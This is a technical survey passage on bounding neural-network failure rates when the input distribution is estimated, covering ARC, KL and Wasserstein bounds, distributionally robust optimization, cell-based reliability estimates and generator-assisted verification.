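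Tests that compare a fixed list of averages can pass an estimated distribution that is badly wrong. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) describes a test of whether a batch of inputs fits a probabilistic circuit, a density model built from sums and products of simple distributions. Each node of the circuit gives a probability to some part of the input. At each chosen node, the test averages this probability over the batch and compares the result with the exact average that the circuit implies. A large gap is evidence against the model, but a gap of zero does not prove a match, because two different distributions can have the same averages at every chosen node.

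### Classifiers that must withstand perturbations

Sehwag and colleagues wanted a test that ignores trivial artefacts, so they made the classifier's task harder. An attacker may now move every image by up to ε before the classifier labels it. Let Racc(ε) be the highest accuracy that any classifier can achieve against the strongest attacker. If the generator's only flaw is a faint artefact, Racc(ε) drops to ½ as soon as ε is large enough to erase it. If the generated images are far from real ones, it stays high for longer. Their measure, ARC, is the area between this curve and ½:

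ARC = ∫ (Racc(ε) − ½) dε, over all ε from 0 upwards.

The conditional Wasserstein distance is the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images of the same class, averaged over classes. Sehwag and colleagues proved that this distance is at least 4 × ARC if real and generated data have the same class proportions.

The proof starts from the cheapest way to move the real images of each class onto the generated images of that class. This pairs each real image x with a generated image x′ at some distance D. If D is at most 2ε, an attacker can move both images to the midpoint between them, where no classifier can tell which was which. The classifier can gain an advantage only from the other pairs, so

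Racc(ε) − ½ ≤ ½ Pr(D > 2ε).

Integrating over ε and substituting t = 2ε gives

ARC ≤ ¼ ∫ Pr(D > t) dt = ¼ E[D].

The last step holds because the average of a non-negative quantity equals the integral, over t ≥ 0, of the probability that it exceeds t. E[D] is the conditional Wasserstein distance because we chose the pairing that minimizes E[D].

A large ARC therefore proves that a proxy is far from the truth, but a proxy can also be far from the truth when ARC is small. Suppose a generator produces perfect pictures of cats and dogs in equal numbers but swaps their labels. ARC is zero because its classifier receives only the pictures. The conditional Wasserstein distance, however, is the full distance between cats and dogs, and a network that labels every real image correctly would fail on every generated one. Milder label errors are a practical concern because some generators produce images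 without labels. Sehwag and colleagues labeled those images with another network, whose mistakes do not affect ARC.

The measured ARC is also only an estimate of the true value. It can be too low if a better classifier exists, or too high if a stronger attack exists. To prove that a proxy is far from the true distribution, an engineer would need a verifier to establish the classifier's robust accuracy.

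To see whether ARC is useful in practice, Sehwag and colleagues trained a network on a million images from each generator, using adversarial training, and measured its robust accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images:

| Generator | Accuracy of four-layer classifier | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 97.0% | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 99.1% | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
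| WGAN-ALP | 99.9% | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 99.7% | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 94.6% | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 99.8% | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 99.7% | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC put all seven generators in the right order. FID ranked StyleGAN above DDPM and put WGAN-ALP last. It still misranked the generators when Sehwag and colleagues computed it with features from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The ordinary four-layer classifier was least accurate on DiffCrBigGAN, which came fifth in the correct order. This is good evidence that perturbations make the comparison more relevant to robustness, although it comes from seven older generators and one dataset. The generators are also ranked by how useful they are for training, and a correct ranking does not show how far even the best one is from the true distribution.

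### Rare inputs

An engineer could compare only the figure of interest, such as the failure rate, instead of a general distance between distributions. This follows the advice of Theis and colleagues to evaluate a model in its intended application. If the network fails on 5% of 10,000 real images but on 2% of the generated ones, the proxy is wrong for this purpose. If it fails on 5% of both, the proxy gives this network's failure rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but the real images had already established that rate. A proxy is most useful for failures too rare to appear in the sample, and an engineer cannot use the sample to check the proxy for those failures.

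To prove this, suppose that the proxy matches the true distribution P exactly. Now choose a region to which P gives no probability, say junctions with a fallen cyclist, and let R be any distribution on that region. Move a probability of δ there:

P′ = (1 − δ) P + δ R.

If the truth is P′, the proxy is wrong because it leaves these junctions out. A test is any rule that takes n recorded inputs and decides whether to reject the proxy. We can produce a sample from P′ by drawing n inputs from P and then replacing each one, independently and with probability δ, by an input from R. With probability (1 − δ)ⁿ we replace none of them, and the test gives the same answer as it would have given under P. Therefore

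|Pr(reject under P′) − Pr(reject under P)| ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ nδ.

With n = 10,000 and δ = 1 in 100,000, the difference is at most 0.1, so a test that rejects a perfect proxy 5% of the time would reject the flawed one at most 15% of the time. To reject the flawed proxy 95% of the time with the same false alarm rate, the engineer would need at least 230,000 recorded inputs.

The argument holds even if the test has unlimited computing power and any number of images from the proxy, so it covers likelihoods, FID, precision and recall, and every possible classifier. It also doesn't depend on how the network behaves in the new region. Even if the network fails on every junction with a fallen cyclist, the recorded inputs are just as unlikely to include one, much as the zero-failure bound cannot fall below about 3/n. The engineer would need another source, such as accident records, to learn how common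 such scenes are. Otherwise, a search for rare failures that relies on the proxy could produce an estimated failure rate of one in a million when the true rate is more than ten times higher.

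## How an error in the distribution changes a robustness figure

Suppose an engineer has a proxy distribution Q and an assumption that limits its distance from the true input distribution P. The engineer can measure a network's failure rate on Q very precisely by drawing enough inputs from Q. The largest possible difference between the failure rates on Q and P depends on how that distance is measured and on whether the claim concerns failures on ordinary inputs or on perturbed ones.

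### Total variation distance

Let A be the set of inputs on which the network fails. Its failure rates on the two distributions are P(A) and Q(A). No event's probability can differ between P and Q by more than the total variation distance t, so

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ t.

For robust accuracy, we let A be the set of inputs that the network misclassifies under some perturbation of size at most ε, and the same bound holds.

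If t is 0.01 and the network fails on 20% of proxy inputs, its true failure rate is between 19% and 21%. But if it fails on only 0.01% of proxy inputs, the true rate can be anywhere from 0% to 1.01%, and the upper end is 101 times the estimate. A proxy that is good enough for a claim about common failures can therefore be useless for a claim about rare ones.

We cannot improve this bound without knowing something about the network. If P and Q have densities, P gives exactly t more probability than Q to the region where P's density is higher than Q's, so a network that fails only and everywhere in that region has a failure rate t higher on P than on Q. The difference may be much smaller for other networks. In the sensor example, estimate B had a total variation distance of 0.30 but gave exactly the right failure rate.

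### From likelihood to total variation

Density models come with a likelihood rather than a total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality connects the two through the KL divergence, measured in nats:

t ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q) / 2).

To prove it, take any event A and write a = P(A) and b = Q(A). The logarithm is concave, so over the inputs that P draws from A, the average of ln(q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p, which is at most ln(b/a). These inputs therefore contribute at least a ln(a/b) to the divergence. The same argument for the inputs outside A gives

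KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The right-hand side is zero when b = a, and its derivative with respect to b is (b − a)/(b(1 − b)). Since b(1 − b) is at most 1/4, the absolute value of the derivative is at least 4|b − a|. Integrating from a to b shows that the right-hand side is at least 2(a − b)². This holds for every event, including the one where a and b differ most, so KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ 2t².

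If a model scores only 0.01 bits per dimension worse than the true distribution, the gap over 3,072 dimensions is 30.7 bits, or about 21 nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives t ≤ 3.3, which guarantees nothing because total variation distance never exceeds 1. For the inequality to guarantee t ≤ 0.01, the divergence must be at most 0.0002 nats, or about 10^(−7) bits per dimension.

With a KL divergence of 21 nats, even a better inequality could not rule out a true failure rate of 100% when the measured rate is one in a billion. Suppose the network fails on one proxy input in a billion, and the true distribution consists of exactly those failing inputs, in the same proportions. The true density is then a billion times the proxy's wherever it is positive, so the KL divergence is ln(10⁹), or 20.7 nats.

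When the divergence is small, the inequality with a and b bounds the rate of rare failures more tightly than Pinsker's does. If the divergence is at most 0.0002 nats and the network fails on 0.0001 of proxy inputs, solving for a gives a true rate of at most 0.00036, compared with the 0.0101 that follows from t ≤ 0.01. However, a proxy that makes every failure half as common as it should be, and is otherwise perfect, has a likelihood only 2 × 10^(−8) bits per dimension worse than the true distribution's, a difference far too small for any published comparison of image models to detect.

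These bounds limit how large the error can be, but the actual error may be much smaller. For example, a proxy might reproduce every scene correctly but make the random camera noise in each pixel value 9% too strong. If the noise is normally distributed and independent between pixels, this can produce a KL divergence of about 0.01 bits per dimension. Pinsker's inequality then gives no useful bound, but a classifier that ignores faint noise would have almost the same failure rate on the proxy as on real images. The bound is loose because it must hold for every network and every proxy with that divergence, including those that produce the billionfold error above.

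### Reweighting old tests

Importance weighting lets an engineer who moves a fleet to a new city reuse the tests from the old one. Write p_old and p_new for the two input densities and F(x) for the function that is 1 when the network fails. The failure rate in the new city is

∫ F(x) p_new(x) dx = ∫ F(x) w(x) p_old(x) dx, with w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the old city, so we can estimate it by weighting each old test by w(x). This works only if every kind of input that occurs in the new city also occurs in the old one, because no weight can make up for a type of junction that the old tests never included.

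The weights depend on two estimated densities. If the estimate of ln p_new − ln p_old is wrong by e(x) at an input x, the weight is wrong by a factor of exp(e(x)). An error of 5 nats, which is only 0.0023 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image, multiplies the weight by about 148. Suppose the two cities are identical, so every weight should be 1. Suppose also that the network failed 50 of 10,000 old tests. If one failed test has this error, it counts as 148 failures, and the estimated failure rate rises from 0.50% to 1.97%. An error of −5 nats would instead remove almost all of that failure's contribution to the estimate.

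If the error is at most δ nats for every input, the expected estimate is the true failure rate multiplied by a factor between exp(−δ) and exp(δ). Unlike the total variation bound, this bound is relative, so it is as useful for rare failures as for common ones. But Guth and colleagues' two networks disagreed by far too much for it to guarantee an estimate within even 10% of the true rate.

Errors that average zero can still inflate the weights. If e(x) is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, the average weight is too large by a factor of exp(12.5), or about 270,000. The engineer can remove this inflation by dividing all weights by their average, but a few tests still dominate the result. With a standard deviation of σ nats, n tests are worth roughly n·exp(−σ²) equally weighted ones. For example, 10,000 tests are worth about 3,700 when σ is 1, about 180 when it is 2, and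 about one when it is 3.

The weights depend only on the difference between the two log densities, so an error that both density models share cancels. For example, if both models underestimate the density of every finely textured image by the same factor, the weights are still correct. This is one reason to estimate the ratio directly with a classifier that separates the two cities' images.

### The average distance to the nearest error

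Wasserstein distance should give better bounds for robustness because it reflects how far apart inputs are, and a network that tolerates small changes handles a photograph and a slightly brighter copy in the same way.

Sehwag and colleagues proved such a bound for the average distance to the nearest error. For an input x with correct label y, let ρ(x, y) be the distance from x to the closest input that the network labels as something other than y. It is zero if the network already misclassifies x. Averaging ρ over a distribution gives the network's average robustness there. The theorem states that if the true and proxy distributions have the same class proportions,

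|average robustness on P − average robustness on Q| ≤ W,

where W is the conditional Wasserstein distance.

For the proof, take two inputs x and x″ of the same class. From x, we can reach an error by first moving to x″ and then going to the error nearest to x″. The nearest error to x cannot be farther away than that, so

ρ(x, y) ≤ d(x, x″) + ρ(x″, y),

where d is the distance between inputs. Now pair true inputs with proxy inputs of the same class in the way that makes the average distance between partners as small as possible. That average is W. Averaging the inequality over all pairs shows that the average robustness on P is at most W more than on Q. Swapping P and Q gives the other direction.

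The bound holds for every classifier. If the average distance to the nearest error is 0.8 on generated images and W is 0.3, the average on real images is between 0.5 and 1.1. Sehwag and colleagues also showed that the bound is tight. For any distribution and any classifier, we can move each input a fixed fraction of the way to its nearest error. The average robustness then falls by exactly the average distance moved, which equals W because no other pairing of original and moved inputs gives a shorter average distance.

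They checked the theorem on artificial data with ten classes, each a normal distribution in 128 dimensions, so that they could calculate a Wasserstein distance exactly. They trained a four-layer network to be robust on this data and created proxies by changing the mean and covariance of each class. The difference in average robustness between the original data and the proxies always stayed below the calculated limit. They calculated this limit with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which has a simple formula for normal distributions. That distance is never smaller than the one in the theorem, so the theorem's own limit is at least as tight as the one they plotted.

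Nobody can calculate W for photographs, and ARC gives only a lower limit on it, whereas the theorem requires an upper limit. Adding real images to the proxy lowers the bound in proportion to their share of the mixture, so combining 50,000 real images with a million generated ones lowers it by less than 5%.

The theorem also applies to two gaps that can arise when engineers train a network on generated images. The network's average robustness on its training images may differ from its average robustness on fresh generated images, and that may differ from its average robustness on real images. More generated images can reduce the first gap, but only a better generator is guaranteed to reduce the second. Sehwag and colleagues leave open whether some training method produces networks for which the second gap is usually much smaller than W.

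### Robust accuracy at a fixed radius

Robust accuracy is measured at a fixed radius, such as 0.5, so a limit on the average distance to the nearest error does not determine it. Suppose every proxy input is 0.51 from its nearest error. Robust accuracy at radius 0.5 is then 100%. If every real input is 0.02 closer to an error than its proxy counterpart, each is 0.49 from an error and robust accuracy is zero, even though W can be as small as 0.02.

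We can still get a bound if we test the proxy at a larger radius. Write R_P(r) for the share of true inputs that have an error within distance r, which is one minus the robust accuracy, and R_Q(r) for the same share under the proxy. Pair the inputs as before, and choose any margin s above 0. If a true input has an error within r, then either its partner is more than s away or its partner has an error within r + s. The partners are W apart on average, so at most a share W/s of them can be more than s apart. Therefore

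R_P(r) ≤ R_Q(r + s) + W/s.

In the example above, a margin of 0.02 gives R_Q(0.52) = 100%, so the bound correctly allows for the possibility that every real input fails. Exchanging P and Q shows that the true rate is at least R_Q(r − s) − W/s for any s up to r.

When r = 0, the ordinary failure rate is at most the proxy's robust failure rate at radius s, plus W/s. A network that is robust on the proxy therefore has some protection against errors in the proxy, even if nobody attacks it. For rare failures, the bound is useful only if W is very small. If s = 0.5, for example, keeping W/s below 0.0001 requires W to be below 0.00005.

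Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, derived the exact worst case for problems of this kind. One of their applications is the probability that an insurer runs out of money when the model of its claims is slightly wrong. Let A be the set of bad outcomes and c(x) the distance from x to A. Among all distributions within Wasserstein distance W of Q, the largest possible probability of A is

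the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λW + E_Q[max(0, 1 − λc(x))].

If we set λ = 1/s, the first term is W/s. The second is at most the probability that c(x) is below s, since max(0, 1 − c(x)/s) is zero for all other inputs and never exceeds 1. This recovers the simple bound. The best λ usually gives a tighter bound, which corresponds to an adversary who wants as many failures as possible and may move inputs by W on average. The adversary moves the proxy inputs closest to A first, until the average reaches W.

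Suppose that under the proxy, the distance from an input to its nearest error is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The robust failure rate at radius 0.5 is then 25%. An input whose nearest error is at distance ρ has to move ρ − 0.5 to become a failure, so moving every input that needs to travel at most u costs u²/4 on average and adds u/2 to the failure rate. Setting the cost equal to W gives an increase of √W:

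| Conditional Wasserstein distance W | Exact worst case at radius 0.5 | Simple bound with the best margin s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.0001 | 26.0% | 26.4% |
| 0.001 | 28.2% | 29.5% |
| 0.01 | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 69.7% |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 100% |

The increase is proportional to the square root of W, so a proxy must be 100 times closer to the true distribution to make the increase ten times smaller. Once W reaches 0.56, the adversary can turn every input into a failure.

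### Distributionally robust optimization

The proxy can be any distribution, including the recorded sample, which is what distributionally robust optimization uses. This method trains a model to minimize its worst-case average loss over a set of distributions around the sample, rather than its average loss on the sample alone. (The loss measures how badly the model does on one input.) If the set contains the true distribution, the worst-case average is an upper limit on the model's true average loss.

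Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, use the set of all distributions within Wasserstein distance ε of the empirical distribution. They point out that a set based on KL divergence would exclude, at any radius, a true distribution that has a density, because the divergence of such a distribution from the empirical one is infinite.

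The worst case over the ball resembles an attack on the training data. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives the formula, which for a loss f and recorded inputs x₁, …, xₙ is

the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λε + (1/n) Σ max over x′ of [f(x′) − λ d(x′, xᵢ)].

An attacker changes each recorded input xᵢ to the x′ that maximizes the loss minus λ times the distance from xᵢ to x′. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker may move every input by up to the same fixed amount. Here the limit applies to the average movement, so the attacker can move a few inputs a long way and leave the rest unchanged.

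### The radius needed to contain the true distribution

To choose ε, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used a result that Fournier and Guillin proved about the distance between a sample and its source. For data with light tails in more than two dimensions, and for ε up to 1, the probability that this distance is ε or more is at most

c₁ exp(−c₂ n ε^d),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the distribution's tails and the dimension d but not on n. We set this equal to the permitted chance of error β and solve for the radius:

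ε = (ln(c₁/β) / (c₂ n))^(1/d).

The radius thus shrinks slowly, at the rate n^(−1/d), and a better proof could improve only the constants. In the earlier example of a uniform distribution on the 3,072-dimensional cube, a ball around the empirical distribution of 50,000 samples must have a radius of at least 13.4 to contain the true distribution.

A ball of that size usually gives a useless bound. In the example with distances spread between 0 and 2, the worst case reached 100% at W = 0.56, the average distance inputs must move to become failures. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) calls the general version of this threshold the critical radius. Above it, for at least one model under consideration, the attacker can move all the probability to the input with the highest loss, so the worst-case average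 no longer depends on the data. A network whose inputs are typically within a distance of 2 of an error has a critical radius of at most about 2 for its failure rate, far below 13.4.

### Bounds that avoid the dimension

For a given loss, the bound holds whenever the worst-case average over the ball is at least as large as the true average, even if the ball doesn't contain the true distribution. The tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) says that containing the true distribution is sufficient but not necessary, and that the smallest valid radius often shrinks much faster as the data grows than the radius needed to contain it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn pointed out that their radius is too cautious in practice, and recommended choosing it by cross-validation, which tests different values on held-out parts of the data.

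Suppose a loss function changes by at most L per unit of distance. Gao shows that its worst-case average over a ball of radius ε is at most its sample average plus Lε. The worst case equals that sum if inputs can be arbitrarily far apart and the loss can keep rising at its steepest rate however far an input moves. If the loss on real inputs lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the average over n samples is at most √(ln 20 / 2n) below the true average. When the worst case equals the sum, a ball of radius √(ln 20 / 2n)/L therefore gives a valid upper limit on the true average at that confidence level. For L = 1 and n = 10,000, the radius is 0.012 in any number of dimensions.

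This argument covers a loss that we fixed before seeing the data. Training uses the data to choose a model, so the guarantee has to hold for every model that training might choose. Gao proved that a radius of order 1/√n is still enough, up to logarithmic factors, under certain conditions on the losses and the data, but his bound has an extra error term of order 1/n. Azizian and colleagues removed this term for twice-differentiable losses, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation function because its slope jumps at zero. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, then proved a similar result for continuous losses on a bounded domain, including those of ReLU networks.

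These theorems remove the dimension from the exponent, but a large network can still need a very large sample. In Le and Malick's theorem, the radius must exceed α/√n, where α is at least 48 times the largest possible loss times a measure of how varied the models are. That measure is proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. If the constant of proportionality and the largest loss were both 1, a network with a million parameters would have an α of at least 48,000, and a radius below 1 would require more than two billion samples. If the engineer has already trained the network, Hoeffding's inequality with 10,000 fresh test inputs gives a much tighter bound on its average loss.

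The restriction to continuous losses also matters, because the failure function F jumps from 0 to 1. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example in which such a jump makes the worst case useless. Every input equals 0, and the loss is 0 there but 1 for any larger value. The sample matches the true distribution, and the true average loss is 0. But a ball of any radius ε above 0 contains the distribution that puts all its probability at ε, so the worst-case average loss is 1.

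We can fix this by replacing the jump with a ramp. Let the loss be 1 for inputs with an error within distance r, fall linearly to 0 as the distance to the nearest error grows from r to r + s, and stay 0 beyond that. This loss lies between the indicators of a robust failure at radius r and at radius r + s. It changes by at most 1/s per unit of distance, so its average differs between P and Q by at most W/s. This gives another proof of the bound for robust accuracy at a fixed radius. However, evaluating the ramp exactly requires a verifier that can find the distance from an input to its nearest error, and a single successful attack is not enough.

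### Sampling error and changes in use

A radius of order 1/√n accounts for the difference between a random sample and its source, but not for the change in data when a fleet moves to another city. Collecting more data in the old city shrinks the radius without making the two cities' data more similar. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, criticise earlier theory because most existing bounds require a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. With such a radius, the method protects against overfitting more than against a change in the distribution.

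The theorem of Azizian and colleagues is an exception. The radius can stay fixed as n grows, provided it is well below the critical radius. If ε_n is the part of the radius ε needed for sampling error, the ball also covers any new distribution within a Wasserstein distance of √(ε(ε − ε_n)) from the source, using the version based on squared distances. With ε = 0.1 and ε_n = 0.01, for example, the ball covers changes of up to 0.095.

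A larger radius has a drawback, which Li and colleagues calculate by comparing the trained model's loss on the new distribution with the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could achieve there. With ordinary training, the excess is at most L times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions, plus terms that don't depend on the training method's settings. They give an example in which the excess grows in proportion to that distance. The bound for distributionally robust training replaces the distance with the gap that remains between the new distribution and the edge of the ball around the old one. A larger ball closes the gap, but it also adds a penalty, because guarding against changes that never happen worsens the model's performance.

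The best radius therefore depends on how large the change will be, which cannot be estimated from the old data. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reliable learning is generally impossible when the change is arbitrary and unknown. They assume partial information about the change and compare distributionally robust training with robust satisficing, which fixes an acceptable loss and then limits how fast the loss can grow as the distribution moves away from the old one. Their analysis favours distributionally robust training when the size of the change is known but its direction is not. Robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the engineer greatly underestimates the size. They tested this on stock-ordering problems with uncertain demand, where a planner may well know that demand will rise. For a camera in a new city, an engineer would have to collect at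 least some images there to learn either the size or the direction of the change.

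## Estimated distributions in reliability assessment, verification and training

Engineers use estimated input distributions to calculate failure rates, to limit the inputs a verifier has to search, and to supply extra images for training. An error in the distribution directly changes the calculated failure rate, and in verification it changes which inputs the proof covers. In training the error may do no harm, because engineers can still measure the finished network on real test images.

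### Adding up failure rates cell by cell

The failure probability λ is an integral over the whole input domain. Zhao and colleagues approximate it by dividing the domain into small cells. For each cell i, they estimate its probability under the operational profile, wᵢ, and the proportion of inputs in the cell that the network misclassifies, λᵢ. The failure probability is then

λ = Σ wᵢ λᵢ.

Estimating wᵢ requires only unlabelled inputs, so if a fleet moves to a new city, the engineer can update the weights without retesting the network, provided that the inputs within each cell stay much the same.

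Their main example, from a public challenge by the company Siemens Mobility, is a network that classifies points in a unit square. The smallest distance between recorded points with different labels was 0.004013, so Zhao and colleagues divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 square cells with sides of 0.004. They multiplied a kernel density estimate at each cell's centre by the cell's area to get wᵢ. To estimate λᵢ, they drew random points in the cell, ran the network on them and counted the wrong labels.

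This count requires a correct label for each cell. If all the recorded points in a cell have the same label, Zhao and colleagues use that label. If the labels differ, they cautiously set λᵢ to 1. In a cell with no recorded points, they use the label that the network gives to most of the random points. The method therefore records no failures in such a cell if the network is wrong everywhere in it.

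The method rests on six assumptions:

- The recorded inputs are a random sample from the operational profile.
- Inputs with different correct labels are always at least a certain distance apart, and the recorded data are enough to estimate that distance.
- All inputs in a cell smaller than this distance have the same correct label.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are uniformly distributed within each cell.
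- The errors in all the estimates of wᵢ and λᵢ are independent.

A sample tends to overstate the distance between classes, because adding points can only reduce the smallest distance found. In a synthetic dataset with more densely packed points, this distance was only 0.002. Zhao and colleagues suggest recalculating the distance as data accumulate, and redrawing the cells if the distance changes much.

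They also concede that independence is hard to justify. Their kernel density estimate has a bandwidth of 0.2, or 50 cell widths, so each recorded point affects the weights of thousands of cells. If the errors in the weights were fully correlated within blocks of 50 by 50 cells, their contribution to the standard deviation of λ would be about 50 times larger than the independence formula gives.

### Results for points and for images

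The table compares the method's estimates with the ordinary test error. The unweighted average treats all tested cells as equally probable.

| Data | Cells tested | Test error | Unweighted average of λᵢ | Estimated λ | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Sparse synthetic points | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Dense synthetic points | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% | 0.53% |
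| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% | none |

In the Siemens example, most failures occur near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common. Weighting by the profile therefore raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%.

However, if the test points come from the operational profile, the test error also estimates λ, and here it is more than three times the upper bound. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' robustness. Another possible explanation is the vote in empty cells, which hides errors where the network has misplaced the boundary between classes. This would fit the results for the synthetic data, where the test error is almost ten times the estimate for sparse points but only 1.5 times for dense ones.

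The upper bound also allows only for random errors in the estimates, not for wrong labels or the bias of the smoothed density. The published figures for the Siemens example may also contain an error. They give a variance of 0.000004, but the stated bound is correct only if this number is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be 0.88%.

Images at full resolution have far too many cells to test, so Zhao and colleagues trained variational autoencoders to compress each MNIST image to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to 16. They estimated the profile of these codes, divided the code space into cells and tested only the most probable ones. For each tested cell, they measured failures in small balls around the corresponding full-size images. The computation takes about 20 hours for MNIST, at 0.43 seconds per cell, and about 43 hours for CIFAR-10, at 6.74 seconds per cell.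 They omitted the variance for simplicity, so neither failure estimate has an upper bound.

The tested cells may hold very little of the profile's probability. Training encourages the codes to follow a standard normal distribution. If they followed it exactly, the density in 8 dimensions would be at most (2π)^(−4), or about 0.00064. Each MNIST cell has sides of 0.1 and a volume of 10^(−8), so all 170,000 together would hold at most about one millionth of the probability. For CIFAR-10 the share would be below 10^(−16). Real codes may be more concentrated, but we can't interpret the estimates of 3.7% and 23.4% without knowing the actual share.

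Zhao and colleagues propose testing cells until they cover, say, 99% of the profile, and assuming that the network always fails in the rest. The result would be an upper limit if the weights were correct, but the assumption adds one percentage point to λ. A claim of one failure in 10,000 would require the tested cells to cover more than 99.99% of the profile.

Errors in the weights matter only if the failure rate differs between cells, because wrong weights that add up to 1 give the right answer when all the λᵢ are equal. On CIFAR-10, the weighted and unweighted averages are almost the same. On MNIST, weighting by the estimated profile reduces the average from 10.7% to 3.7%, so an error in that profile could change the result greatly.

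The CIFAR-10 estimate of 23.4% is nearly three times the test error. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the network's poor robustness to perturbations. But a 16-number code cannot preserve much detail of a 3,072-coordinate photograph, and if the tested images were reconstructed from such codes, blur may also have caused errors. The estimate doesn't separate the two causes.

They suggest several extensions. An engineer could estimate the profile from unlabelled data collected in use, update it as new inputs arrive, and watch for sudden changes. The engineer could also replace the uniform distribution within cells with realistic variations, such as changes in lighting. If a formal verifier could prove part of a cell free of errors, the engineer could count only the rest as failures.

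### Putting a generator in front of the network

Verifiers and falsifiers both search for inputs that violate a stated property, but only verifiers can prove that none exist. If either tool searches the whole input domain, it often returns an image that looks like coloured static.

*Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by placing a generative model in front of the network under test. The model turns a short list of latent numbers z into an image M(z), which the network N then processes. Existing tools can treat N(M(z)) as one larger network and search over z. Most of these tools need a bounded search region, so the paper limits each latent number to the range from −c to c.

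One study tried four falsifiers and three verifiers on a network that classifies pictures of clothing. One of the 20 properties it tested was that whenever the network classifies an image as a sneaker, it should rank "sandal" above "shirt". The study judged how realistic each violation was by how well a separate, larger autoencoder could reconstruct the image, with a score of 1 for a perfect match. The median score was below 0.1 for violations found without a generator and above 0.6 for those found with one. The violations found with a generator often looked like boots, trousers or sandals.

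A weakness of this measure is that the violations found with a generator often scored higher than real test images. An autoencoder reconstructs simple images more easily, so a high score may mean that an image is simple rather than common.

The generator also allowed one verifier, nnenum, to complete 25 proofs, while no verifier proved any of these properties for the original network. To make this possible, Toledo and colleagues used a very small generator, with two latent numbers and one hidden layer of 24 neurons. All its images lie on a surface of at most two dimensions in a 784-dimensional space. If real pictures of clothing vary in more than two directions, practically none lie exactly on that surface. The proofs cover every image that the generator can produce within the latent limits, but not a real photograph that differs slightly from all of these.

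The latent limits also leave out part of the generator's distribution. With c = 3 and two latent numbers, they include 99.5% of its draws. With 512 latent numbers, the same limits would include only 25%, because a draw is left out if any one of its numbers falls outside them.

Toledo and colleagues tested 93 generative models and found that the choice of model affected how many violations a search found. In one experiment, they combined the clothing network with 90 autoencoders of different sizes. A falsifier found between 866 and 1,306 violations in 1,500 attempts, depending on how many latent numbers the autoencoder used. With eight latent numbers, generators with more layers gave fewer but more realistic violations. A search may therefore find few violations because the generator produces little variety, rather than because the network is safe.

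The effect was larger for DroNet, a network that steers a drone from camera images. It had to satisfy ten properties, such as not turning sharply when the predicted risk of a collision is low. The falsifier found violations of all ten without a generator, six with an autoencoder, and two with a generative adversarial network. Some of the missing violations probably involved unrealistic images, but others may involve real scenes that one of the generators cannot produce. Toledo and colleagues left the verifiers out of this experiment because those tools could not handle networks of this size.

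### Searching only high-density inputs

VeriFlow, a tool by Abu Zaid and colleagues, uses a normalizing flow instead of an autoencoder. A flow is invertible, so every image has a latent code and the images the model generates are not confined to a lower-dimensional surface. The engineer can also choose a search region that has a given probability under the model, such as the densest region containing 90% of the probability.

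In a general flow, the latent codes of the densest images can form a region with a very complicated shape. VeriFlow simplifies this region by using layers that stretch volume by the same factor everywhere. The density of an image is then the density of its latent code multiplied by a constant, so the densest images correspond to the densest codes. Abu Zaid and colleagues choose a latent distribution whose density depends only on the sum of the absolute values of the latent numbers and falls as this sum grows, so the densest codes are those whose sum is below a limit. This region has flat sides and the flow is piecewise linear, so common verifiers can handle both.

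In experiments with MNIST digits reduced to 10 by 10 pixels, Abu Zaid and colleagues searched for images that a classifier labelled as 7 or 8 with low confidence. The search returned noise without the flow, but recognisable digits when it was limited to the densest 1% of the flow's distribution. These digits were more useful for diagnosing the classifier, but the search excluded the other 99% of the distribution. High density can also favour plain images, as Guth and colleagues found for photographs.

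Before using the flow on full-size MNIST images, Abu Zaid and colleagues compared the sizes of the latent codes of real zeros with the sizes the model predicts. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.0375, which could be due to chance. The model also requires the codes to point in all directions, and they clearly failed a test of this. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the high-density region probably contains the real images it should, along with some unrealistic ones. The extra images don't weaken a proof, although they make it harder to obtain, and a violation found among them may not matter in practice.

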